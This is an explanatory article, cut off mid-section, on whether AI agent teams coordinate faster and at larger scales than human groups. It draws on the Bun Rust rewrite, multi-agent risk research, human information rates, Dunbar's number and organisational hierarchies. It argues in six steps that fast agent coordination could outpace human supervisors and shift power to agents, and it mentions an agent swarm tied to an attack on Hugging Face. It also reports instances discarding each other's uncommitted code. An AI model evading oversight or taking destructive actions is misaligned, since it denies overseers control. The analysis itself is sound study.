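# Coordination among AI systems at scales and speeds beyond human organisations

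## The claim and its terms

Coordination means fitting together the actions of several people or machines to produce a joint result. People coordinate by talking, writing and meeting, which all take time. This is one reason armies have platoons and research institutes have departments. Some researchers expect AI systems to work together much faster than people, and in larger groups than people can manage, because programs can post to a shared board in a fraction of a second, copy their working state, or merge what they have learned. If they are right, whoever directs such a group gains a great deal of power, and its supervisors may struggle to follow what it does.

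Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he moved its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language to another over 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude running at once. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Claude's rewrite happened, but the engineers' year is Sumner's own estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The estimate may be low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a human rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because developers keep adding features to the old code while the team copies it. More importantly here, the copies of Claude also wrote code faster than people (about 1,300 lines a minute between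 them at the peak) and worked through the night, so good coordination can explain only part of the time saved.

### Agents, instances and channels

An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task, for example by running code or sending messages. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run many copies of the model, and each running copy is called an instance. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the vast cost of training over millions of instances, which gives them an ongoing reason to run many.

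An agent team is a set of agents that work on a shared task and can exchange messages. A swarm is an agent team with hundreds or thousands of agents. For example, *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (CBS News, 2026) connects a swarm of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents with the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Sumner's instances wrote 690 million of them. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and every instance has its own. Two instances of the same model therefore share what training put into the weights, but not what either has read since. Sumner used this separation in code review, where the reviewing instances saw each change but not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it. Where he wanted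 the instances to share knowledge, he had to supply it in a written porting guide that they all worked from.

Two quantities describe a channel between agents. Bandwidth is how much information it carries per second, measured in bits. Latency is the delay between sending a message and the receiver acting on it. High bandwidth does not guarantee low latency. A lorry full of hard disks has enormous bandwidth but a latency of hours, while a shouted "stop" carries almost no information but takes effect at once. Even on a fast network, an AI agent's latency includes the wait until it finishes its current step and reads its messages.

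### Communication, coordination and cooperation

Much writing on AI agents conflates communication, coordination and cooperation. Agents communicate when a message from one reaches another, and they coordinate when their actions fit together. Cooperation requires that their interests are aligned enough for them to act jointly.

Coordination is usually defined as managing dependencies among activities. Two cooks who need the same oven, for example, have a dependency to manage. The definition comes from organisation research and appears in Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994). *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey of agents built on language models, uses a nearly identical one. A group's coordination cost is the time and effort it spends managing dependencies instead of doing the work itself.

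A group can sometimes manage dependencies through a shared convention instead of messages. Drivers who all keep to the left, for example, don't need to discuss which side to use. The Bun rewrite needed a convention within about two minutes of starting its first full run, when instances sharing one folder began to undo each other's work. One instance ran a command that sets aside all uncommitted changes, another ran the command that brings them back, and then an instance ran a command that discards them. Sumner responded by prohibiting such commands, which required no extra communication between instances.

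Agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate if they follow different conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, by now an old model, on the American rule that drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian rule that they move left. In simulation, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" for the general problem of getting separately trained agents to work together with no earlier contact. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) studies this problem in agents based on large language models (LLMs).

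AI agents can also fail to coordinate when every message arrives. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents one new feature each to add to the same program. In one pairing, one agent had to make stored images changeable and the other had to add backups, and both jobs meant altering the same routine for saving data. Each agent worked on its own copy of the program and could message its partner at any time. The software delivered every message immediately, and the partner saw it at its next step. At the end, the researchers merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. In some failures, agents agreed by message where their code should connect and then wrote something else. In others, agents overwrote changes they had expected to merge cleanly. A failed merge counted as a failure for both agents, so neither gained from it.

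Conflicting interests alone can prevent coordination. Suppose ten fishing fleets share one ground, have working radios, and know exactly what catch the stock can bear. Each extra tonne earns the fleet that lands it 1 unit but reduces the ten fleets' future catch by a total of 2 units, spread evenly. A fleet that lands an extra tonne therefore gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, but if all ten do it, each ends up with 1 − 2 = −1. The fleets know which actions would fit together and could carry them out, but they fail to because each does better by landing the extra tonne, whatever the others do.

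Hammond and colleagues keep separate names for these failures: miscoordination where agents have the same goal, conflict where their goals differ. The remedies differ too. A better plan or a shared convention helps the coding agents, while the fleets need something that changes what each one gains, such as quotas with fines. (Usage is not uniform. Khatua and colleagues apply "cooperation" to any work towards a shared goal, including work that founders on bad planning.)

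Having "the same goal" is also a strict condition. Hammond and colleagues count a goal as common only if the agents rank all outcomes identically, as when a team wins together or not at all. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win are rivals, even though their goals match in a sense.

### Where the idea comes from

The expectation predates current AI systems. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman considered software copies of human minds and argued that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Sotala set out most of the present argument. He observed that people can listen and read only so fast before they lose comprehension, whereas digital minds could exchange far more at once,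 and that near-identical minds would misunderstand each other less. He also drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that large groups of self-interested people struggle to secure a shared good because each member's contribution makes almost no difference and each is tempted to leave the effort to others. Sotala reasoned that copies built without self-interest would not have this problem.

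The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with three forms that a superhuman intellect might take:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system.
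- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer in kind, roughly as people are cleverer than other animals.

The claim about coordination mainly concerns the collective form of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that such a system improves when someone adds more intellects or organises them better. The guide adds that the task must divide into parts that can be done in parallel, and that the intellects must spend effort communicating. Real agent teams mix the forms; Sumner's, for example, was collective because it had 64 instances, and each instance was also fast.

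Bostrom also listed reasons to expect digital minds to do well as groups, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, so a brain can be only about 60 centimetres across if any two parts are to exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds. Signals at the speed of light would allow the same exchange within a machine the size of a dwarf planet. Programs can also share memories, so a billion copies could synchronise their records and each would know whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has since made a related comparison between digital and human learning.

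Bostrom's remaining point is what he called "goal coordination". A "copy clan", meaning a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the inefficiency that human groups suffer because their members want different things. In the terms used here, that is an advantage in cooperation. It would solve the fishing fleets' problem but not the coding agents' problem. In practice, copies also don't automatically have a common goal. Sumner gave instances of the same model opposed jobs, with some writing code and others looking for reasons why it was wrong.

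Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reach a similar expectation by a different argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, among them larger primate groups, language, and then writing, law and bureaucracy. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, so that the system was in effect more intelligent than he was. They expect AI to continue the series through agents that copy themselves, hand out subtasks and recombine the results, rather than through one giant mind that improves itself. They want these agents to have different perspectives and treat disagreement as a resource, whereas Bostrom's copy clan works well because its members are alike. They think institutions hold such a society together, just as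 a court works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them.

### The argument in six steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Slow communication limits human groups.
2. AI systems have much faster channels among themselves.
3. Faster channels let larger groups coordinate.
4. Larger coordinated groups achieve more.
5. The people who supervise these groups stay at human speed.
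6. So oversight weakens, and power shifts to whoever directs the agents, or to the agents themselves.

Someone can accept (1) and (2) and still reject (3). According to premise (1), slow communication is one limit on human groups, but it may not be the limit that holds them back. A group may instead stall because nobody knows which tasks depend on which, and faster communication alone would not fix that.

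Hammond and colleagues nonetheless give a good argument for (3). If agents have the same preferences and can communicate, one of them can announce what it will do and the rest can plan around it, and none has a reason to lie or deviate. On a fast channel, an announcement can reach a thousand agents about as easily as ten. But the announcer has to know that something needs settling, and all the agents have to take its words to mean the same actions. Hammond and colleagues raise both conditions, and bandwidth alone does not guarantee either.

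Premise (4) can fail even if (3) holds. Imagine a thousand agents that coordinate flawlessly on a job of which one tenth has to happen in strict sequence. Sotala cites a formula for this from computer science, Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work can go on in parallel, n workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

With f = 0.9, ten agents are about 5.3 times as fast as one, 64 agents about 8.8 times, and a thousand about 9.9 times. The speedup never exceeds 10, however many agents are added. In a standard reply that Sotala also reports, the computer scientist John Gustafson argued that in practice people give a bigger machine a bigger problem, and that mostly the divisible part grows. So (4) depends on the work as well as on the group. It looks strong for translating 1,448 files of code, and weaker for a proof in which every step needs the one before.

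The conclusion (6) contains two claims that depend on different premises. A shift of power requires (4), because a large group that achieves little gives nobody an advantage. Where the power goes depends on whether the agents serve their director's aims or other aims. Oversight could weaken without (4), and even without (3). A thousand agents that exchange messages faster than people can read them are hard to supervise even when they coordinate badly, unless the supervisors can judge them by their results or have other machines read the messages.

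## How fast people exchange information

Whether slow communication limits human groups depends first on how much one person can tell another in a second. Information theory measures this in bits. One bit halves the possibilities. A listener guessing the next syllable from 32 equally likely ones needs 5 bits to settle it, and from 256 needs 8, as CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains. When some options are likelier than others, the average falls. The general formula is

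H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each option in turn. Two equally likely options give 1 bit. If one of them turns up nine times in ten, they give only 0.47 bits, because the listener can usually guess.

### Speech

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, measured how fast speech conveys information in 17 languages from nine families across Europe and Asia. They recorded 170 native speakers reading aloud 15 texts that had much the same meaning in every language. They counted the syllables in each text by dictionary pronunciation and divided by the reading time, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. Then they used separate written collections to calculate, in bits, how uncertain a syllable is on average given the syllable before it in the same word. Multiplying syllables per second by bits per syllable gives bits per second.

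Across the languages studied, speech conveyed an average of 39 bits a second, with a standard deviation of 5. A Basque syllable carries 4.8 bits and a Vietnamese one 8.0, so conveying 39 bits takes about eight syllables of Basque or five of Vietnamese. People speak faster in languages that carry less information per syllable. Coupé and colleagues suggest that speaking an information-dense language fast would require too much planning from the speaker and could overload the listener.

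It is less certain that the rate is universal. Readers commenting on Language Log's *Speed vs. efficiency in speech production and reception* (2019) objected that the sample omits several of the world's largest language families. *A Cross-Language Perspective on Speech Information Rate* (Pellegrino, Coupé and Marsico, 2011), an earlier comparison of seven languages, also found that languages with more information per syllable are spoken more slowly, but not that this necessarily makes the information rate constant. For coordination, the maximum rate matters more than the exact average, and it is low. The fastest speaker in the 2019 recordings reached 9.1 syllables a second, about 38% faster than the mean of 6.6.

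Teams exchange information more slowly when they work in a foreign language. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* compared first- and second-language speakers reading the same texts in English, French and Spanish. The second-language speakers produced fewer syllables per second and used more syllables for each text, so they conveyed substantially less information per second.

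### Reading and typing

*Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) estimates that each character of written English carries about 1.22 bits of information for someone who has read everything before it. The estimate is based on 172,954 predictions by 683 people, who guessed newspaper sentences one character at a time. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits, so readers can predict most of what they read.

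*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses a round figure of 1 bit per character and five characters per word, so dividing words per minute by 12 gives bits per second. The table below applies this conversion to several activities. Using Ren and colleagues' figure would raise every result by about a fifth.

The reading speeds come from Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), which pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and concluded that earlier estimates were too high. The largest typing dataset comes from *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, in which Dhakal, Feit and colleagues tested 168,000 online volunteers. Most computer users type 30 to 60 words a minute, according to Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes*. The average typing speed comes from Discover Magazine's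 *Young People on Cellphones Are Catching Up to Their Parents’ Keyboard Typing*, which also reports that people typing with two thumbs on a phone manage about 38 words a minute. The listening figure comes from *A Lingering Question Addressed*, which cites several studies in which people still understood sped-up speech well.

| Activity (English) | Words a minute | Bits a second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
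| Typing, average | 52 | 4 | Discover Magazine |
| Typing, advanced | 120 | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Narrating a presentation, recommended pace | 160 | 13 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 15 | Brysbaert |
| Reading silently, non-fiction | 238 | 20 | Brysbaert |
| Listening, up to | 275 | 23 | *A Lingering Question Addressed* |

People take in language faster than they produce it. Typing a message at average speed takes more than four times as long as reading it.

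Reading aloud conveys 15 bits a second by the estimate used here, but 39 by Coupé and colleagues' measurements. Most of the gap probably arises because Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable only from the previous one in the same word. The lower estimate is based on people guessing letters, who can use the whole sentence so far and so find each new letter less surprising. Coupé and colleagues also left out the longer pauses, which raises their figure. The lower figure is therefore closer to what an attentive listener learns.

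### The case for ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister think these numbers reflect a general limit. In their view, almost all human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather around a billion.

Estimates of how fast people exchange information count only differences that matter to the task. When a typist copies a manuscript, the choice of key counts, but how hard the typist presses it or whether they yawn does not. Meister explains in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that an expert typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

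To test whether slow fingers limit how fast people process information, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder inspected his for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in 65 / 5.5 ≈ 12 bits a second with little need for fast fingers. Memory contests give similar results. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second, and another who memorised binary digits for five minutes took in about 5.

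The number is rough. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second to 50 for recognising objects, and they say many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. Their figure for reading, 28 to 45 bits a second, looks too high, because at five letters a word it implies at least 336 words a minute, well above Brysbaert's average. Even at 50 bits a second, people are very slow compared with any modern data link.

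Network speeds count every bit sent, while the human figure counts only useful ones. Plain computer text typically uses 8 bits per letter, of which only about 1 is information in the sense used here. Even after correcting for this, a home connection of 100 million bits a second could deliver English text about a million times faster than a person can use it.

Critics have mostly objected to what the count leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. His objection matters for neuroscience but has little bearing on coordination, because people don't use those signals to pass information to colleagues.

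Zheng and Meister predict that someone with a brain-computer interface (BCI), an implant that reads signals directly from the brain, would still communicate at about 10 bits a second and might as well use a telephone. Paradromics' *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* objects that this assumes the 10 bits capture everything. Paradromics makes brain implants, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

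A better version of this worry doesn't depend on implants. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the rate as the uncertainty a person can remove each second about the outcome of a given task, so what counts as information depends on the task. A hesitant tone is noise when someone takes dictation, but in a planning meeting it may be the most useful thing a speaker conveys. If a listener could distinguish eight equally likely attitudes each second, tone would raise the rate from 13 bits per second to 16, a real gain that would still leave people slow.

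### How shared background stretches a message

Bits measure how much a message reduces the listener's uncertainty, but not how much happens as a result, so they understate what people can convey.

Suppose a lifeboat crew has rehearsed 16 drills and the captain uses each equally often. Naming one takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so a single word is enough. Explaining the same drill to a newcomer might take 300 words, or about 1,500 bits on the conversion above. The crew can also respond quickly. In classic experiments that Zheng and Meister review, people pressed the key that matched whichever lamp lit up. Each doubling of the number of lamps added one bit and lengthened their reaction time by about 0.2 seconds, a rate of about 5 bits a second. Picking one drill from 16 should therefore add less than a second to the crew's reaction time.

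The captain's single word is enough only because someone taught the crew all 16 drills beforehand, and it is no use in a situation they never rehearsed. Shared background lets people send information early, when there is time, so that they can say less later. This works well for fire drills, which can be taught in advance, but badly for news.

Ordinary language works the same way. *Cross-Linguistic Trade-Offs and Causal Relationships Between Cues to Grammatical Subject and Object* reviews evidence that speakers shorten or omit whatever the listener can already infer. In "Pass it", the speaker leaves out who should do the passing and says "it" for an object the listener can usually identify.

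Even a short request relies on a lot of shared knowledge. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* estimates that a learner of English picks up about 12.5 million bits by adulthood, nearly all of it the meanings of words. The estimate is rough, with a range of 0.8 million to 41 million bits. At 10 bits a second, sending 12.5 million bits would take about 347 hours. Two people who speak the same language have each already learned this information, and two surgeons who trained in the same specialty have also each learned the knowledge specific to it.

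A more compact language might not help people exchange information faster, because language may already fit the way they process it. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* (Futrell and Hahn, 2025) studied codes that limit how much information the earlier part of a message carries about the later part. In simulations, such codes broke messages into pieces that resemble words and phrases. Real languages also scored lower on this measure than artificial baselines. If Futrell and Hahn are right, much of the structure of language is an adaptation to people's limited ability to process a sequence, and a denser code would run into the same limit.

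### One conversation at a time

Groups of people routinely get round a slow channel by running many in parallel, but an individual can't. At a party, a guest can follow one voice through the noise but not several. Zheng and Meister point out that the ear handles many frequencies at once, yet the brain selects a single speaker before it has divided the sound into words. They find the same pattern in people who face two tasks at once, who must delay the second, and in chess grandmasters, who consider possible moves one after another. Nobody has a good explanation for why a brain with so many spare neurons works this way.

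People also forget much of what they hear, so a team has to repeat things or write them down. Even the world champion in the five-minute binary digits event, who had trained for it, recalled only 1,467 digits, which is less information than the 300-word drill above contains.

Expertise is even harder to pass on. An engineer who has spent ten years on a system can't hand over the connections between her brain cells, so she has to turn what she knows into words and examples, and her successor has to practise until he has rebuilt that knowledge. She may never have put some of it into words.

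If a manager explains something to 100 colleagues one by one, and each explanation takes ten minutes, she needs 1,000 minutes, or about two full working days. If she gives a single lecture instead, everyone hears it in ten minutes.

The lecture leaves almost no time for replies, however. If she sets aside half of it for questions, each listener gets three seconds, or about eight words. If she gives each listener a full minute, the session runs 100 minutes longer and everyone sits through 99 other people's questions. The lecture therefore works when she already knows what everyone needs to hear, but fails if only a listener knows the important fact.

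Writing helps, because her colleagues can all read in parallel, each when it suits them. At the recommended speaking pace, her ten minutes come to 1,600 words, which an average typist needs about 31 minutes to write and a colleague about 7 to read. One person can easily inform many, but hearing back from them is slow in any medium. If all 100 colleagues send back 100 words, she has 42 minutes of reading before she answers anyone.

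She could also use relays. She briefs one colleague, the two of them each brief another, and so on, doubling the number of informed people every ten minutes. Everyone knows after seven rounds, or 70 minutes, but some have heard it seventh-hand and have to send their questions back through the same chain. Layers of management involve a similar compromise.

For individuals, the evidence for premise (1) is strong where information is new to the person receiving it, and strongest where one person must combine what many others know. The evidence is weak for work that people have rehearsed together, because a few bits can then trigger a lot of coordinated action. Slow communication by individuals also does not prove that the group is slow, because members of a well-organised group may rarely need to tell each other anything.

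## How large human groups get, and what limits them

### Dunbar's number

Dunbar's number is an estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain, usually put at about 150. The British anthropologist Robin Dunbar derived it from the brains of monkeys and apes. Primates that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of it. Dunbar argues that this is because each animal has to keep track of its relationships with the others, and the neocortex limits how many it can follow.

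Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, fitted a line to data on 36 primate genera (groups of closely related species):

log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ R

Here N is the mean group size and R is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The human neocortex takes up about 1,006 of the brain's 1,252 cubic centimetres, so R is about 4.1. The formula gives a mean group size of 148, with a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 231. The human ratio is about 50% higher than that of any other primate, so Dunbar had to extrapolate well beyond his data, as he acknowledged.

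He then looked for human groups of this size. In small-scale societies he found overnight camps of 30 to 50 people and tribes of 500 to 2,500. Villages and clans fell between these, averaging 148 people in the nine societies with accurate counts. The Hutterites, a religious group who farm communally in North America, split a community when it reaches about 150. Counts of personal networks give similar numbers. The review *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists averages between 78 and 250, with an overall mean of about 154. These include 153.5 people for Christmas card lists and 144 for American wedding guest lists.

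These matches are weaker evidence than they look, because people live in groups of many sizes at once and Dunbar asked only whether some kind of group had the predicted size. If he had predicted 40, for example, the camps would have matched.

The primate calculation itself has also been challenged. Related species resemble each other because they share ancestors, so they aren't fully independent data points. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with newer brain data and methods that account for shared ancestry. Their estimates of average human group size ranged from 16 to 109, depending on the method. The analysis they considered best gave 69, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 292. Across all the main analyses, the intervals ranged from 2 to 520, and they concluded that a limit on human group size can't be derived this way.

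Dunbar replied in The Conversation's *Dunbar’s number* that his critics had used the wrong kind of regression. Ordinary least squares assumes that brain size contains no error. If there is error, the fitted line is too shallow, and the prediction for humans, who are far out along the line, is too low. On the same data, he wrote, least squares predicts 71 and his own method, reduced major axis regression, predicts 158. He is right about the direction of the bias, although in 1993 he had reported that least squares gave an equation of about the same magnitude. His reply concerns the best estimate, but the wide intervals around it are the more damaging part of the critique. Lind and Lindenfors add in The Conversation's *Why we dispute Dunbar’s number* that the link between brain size and group size can disappear when the analysis includes other facts about primates' lives, and that diet may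 predict brain size better.

Even if 150 is correct, it limits how many people someone can know well, not how many can work together. The Hutterites say they split their communities because peer pressure no longer controls behaviour in larger ones, and they would rather divide than create a police force. Dunbar also cites research on farming villages in New Guinea, where communities above about 150 needed formal roles to hold together. Groups can therefore grow past 150, on Dunbar's own evidence, if rules and ranks take over from personal acquaintance.

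In Dunbar's theory, group size also depends on communication. Monkeys and apes maintain their bonds by grooming one partner at a time, and Dunbar calculated that people in groups of 148 would have to spend 42% of the day on it, about twice what any primate can spare. He proposed that language took over from grooming because a speaker can reach several listeners at once. Groups of 148 are about 2.8 times as large as the average chimpanzee group, so each speaker should reach about 2.8 listeners. The average in a university refectory was 2.4. If Dunbar is right, a better channel has already enlarged human groups once, which would support premise (3), that faster channels let larger groups coordinate. But his calculation relies on the disputed figure of 148.

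### Links and layers

A group in which everyone deals directly with everyone else soon becomes unmanageable. Each of n people can form a link with n − 1 others, and this counts every link twice, so the number of links is

n(n − 1) / 2

Doubling the size of a large group roughly quadruples the number of links between pairs of members. Five people have 10 links, and 150 have 11,175. A group of 1,200, about the size of the swarm in the Hugging Face attack, has 719,400.

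If every link takes time, there is a size beyond which new members reduce what the group produces. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* expresses this as

output = aNᵝ − cN²

where N is the number of people, a measures their productivity, β says how output would grow with numbers if coordination were free, and c is the cost of coordination. As long as β is below 2, output peaks at

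N* = (aβ / 2c)^(1 / (2 − β))

In the simplest case, β = 1, each person adds the same amount of output before losses to coordination are subtracted. If a is 300 times c, output peaks at 150 people and falls to zero at 300, when coordination uses up everything the group produces. Halving c doubles the best size to 300. This is premise (3) in its simplest mathematical form, but c covers all losses to coordination, and sending messages may account for a small part of them.

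Companies with 100,000 employees exist, so large groups must avoid most of these links. The usual method is a hierarchy, where each person deals mainly with one superior and a few subordinates. The number of people who report directly to one superior is the span of control. With a span of s and L levels, a full hierarchy holds

1 + s + s² + … + s^(L−1) = (sᴸ − 1) / (s − 1)

people. With a span of seven, four levels hold 400 people and five hold 2,801. The larger organisation needs only 2,800 reporting links, compared with 3,921,400 if everyone dealt with everyone.

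Layers of management delay messages and lose detail. In the five-level organisation, a message between two front-line workers in different branches passes through seven managers if it follows the reporting lines. If each manager takes half a day to deal with it, it arrives after three and a half days. If each front-line worker writes a one-page report and each manager condenses seven pages into one, the head of the organisation reads seven pages that summarise the workers' 2,401.

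Doubling the number of subordinates each manager can handle, from 7 to 14, would remove only one of the five levels, because four levels would then hold 2,955 people.

### How armies divide themselves

Armies keep their spans even smaller. The table gives the sizes in the U.S. Army's *Corps and Division Operations*.

| Unit | Made up of | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Team | individual soldiers | 4 |
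| Squad | 2–3 teams | 8–16 |
| Platoon | 2–4 squads | 16–44 |
| Company | 3–5 platoons | 60–200 |
| Battalion | 3–5 companies | 300–1,000 |
| Brigade | 3 or more battalions | 1,500–3,200 |
| Division | 3 brigades | 10,000–16,000 |
| Corps | 2–5 divisions | 20,000–40,000 |

Dunbar considers the military company good evidence for his number, about 150, because armies have strong reasons to find the largest unit that works. But a range of 60 to 200 soldiers would fit many theories, and the company is only one of eight layers of army organisation. It's hard to say why the company's size should reflect a limit of the brain when the battalion's doesn't.

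The small span at every level is more informative. The British general Ian Hamilton argued in the early 1920s that one brain can effectively direct three to six others. The management consultant V. A. Graicunas gave an arithmetical reason in *Relationship in Organization* (1933). A superior has to consider each subordinate alone, each subordinate's dealings with every other, and each possible group of them. By his count, n subordinates produce

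n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1)

relationships. Four subordinates produce 44, five produce 100 and six produce 222. Most of these combinations never need anyone's attention, so the formula greatly exaggerates the burden. It does capture why a superior can handle more people when their jobs are separate, as with sales staff in different towns, than when each one's actions affect the rest.

Larger military formations usually take longer to complete a task, so their commanders have to decide earlier, according to *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command. The manual also warns commanders against asking for too much information, because their staff then struggle to find what matters, a problem that faster radios wouldn't fix. Commanders are instead supposed to name the few facts they need for their next decisions.

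Much of the manual explains how to coordinate with fewer messages. Commanders state the aim of an order and the reason for it, and leave the method to their subordinates. They assign each unit an area with clear boundaries, where it can mostly act freely. Standard procedures settle routine matters in advance, as the lifeboat crew's drills did.

Shared background and a shared channel can also make a large force react quickly. In January 1991, the commander of a US corps in Saudi Arabia heard over the radio that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border. Within seconds, one subordinate who had been listening reported that he had alerted two helicopter battalions, and another reported that he had ordered a unit forward to investigate. Neither had waited for an order, which the manual attributes to training and trust.

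Leaving decisions to subordinates works less well when the subordinates depend on the same resource. During the German advance through the Ardennes in 1940, thousands of vehicles had to share a few roads, and some commanders ignored their assigned routes. The general in charge blamed these decisions for most of the problems and threatened offenders with the death penalty.

### Small and large research teams

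Research teams have grown steadily for decades. In an influential 2019 paper, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They concluded that small teams more often open new directions, while large teams mostly develop existing ones.

Their measure, the disruption index, looks at what later papers cite. If a paper replaces the work it was built on, later papers should cite it alone. If it extends that work, they should cite both. The index is

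D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. With F = 100, B = 50 and R = 250, for example, D is 50 / 400 = 0.125. Across the whole dataset, D fell as teams grew.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli later found the opposite after allowing for how many references and citations a paper had. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) attributed the disagreement to Petersen and his colleagues counting only citations from a paper's first five years. Lin and colleagues reproduced that result with the same statistical model, but the advantage of small teams returned when they counted ten years or more. They think small teams' discoveries take longer to gain recognition.

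Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that larger teams score lower on the index because they cite more references, even if their work is just as original. The more references a paper has, the more likely a later paper is to cite at least one of them, and so to count towards B instead of F, which lowers the score. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers with two or more authors until their lists were as short as those of single-author papers. Larger teams then scored higher than smaller ones, whether the count covered two years of citations or all of them.

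The deletions in this test could have created part of the new pattern, because deleting references automatically raises a paper's score and only papers with several authors lost any. Huang and Xie treat the test as a diagnosis of the index and don't claim that it isolates a cause, so they also propose a measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. On this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

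In tests on six collections of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize work, the new measure ranked a randomly chosen celebrated paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection. The old index did so 26% to 79% of the time. This is strong evidence against the old index, but weaker evidence that the new one measures originality. A paper cited much more often than its references scores high on the new measure, and prizewinning papers are cited a great deal, so the measure may partly track fame.

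The 2019 study is not enough to conclude that large groups are bad at original research, since Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades. That difference doesn't show that adding people makes research more original, because teams with better ideas or more money may attract more members. Most of this evidence also concerns teams of one to ten people, which are far smaller than the largest collaborations.

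*Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass*, a 2015 paper on the mass of a fundamental particle, has 5,154 authors, with about 13.3 million possible links between them. They came from ATLAS and CMS, two collaborations that each run a giant detector at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each collaboration had built its own detector and analysed its own data, so most members of one had no need to talk to members of the other. A much smaller group combined the results statistically at the end.

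The same pattern repeats inside each collaboration. Institutes are responsible for particular components, which must meet agreed specifications, and small teams carry out each analysis before colleagues review it. The author list includes the people who built and ran the detector as well as the analysts. Thousands of people can produce one result by dividing the work until most of them coordinate closely with only a few others.

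### Adding people to a late project

Adding people speeds up work less when they can't divide it cleanly. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. The main causes he gave were that the existing team has to train the newcomers and that a larger team has more lines of communication to maintain.

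For example, five programmers might each work 40 hours a week, with every pair spending one of those hours coordinating. Each programmer then spends four hours coordinating and has 36 left, which gives the team 180 hours a week. With 1,800 hours of work remaining, they need ten weeks.

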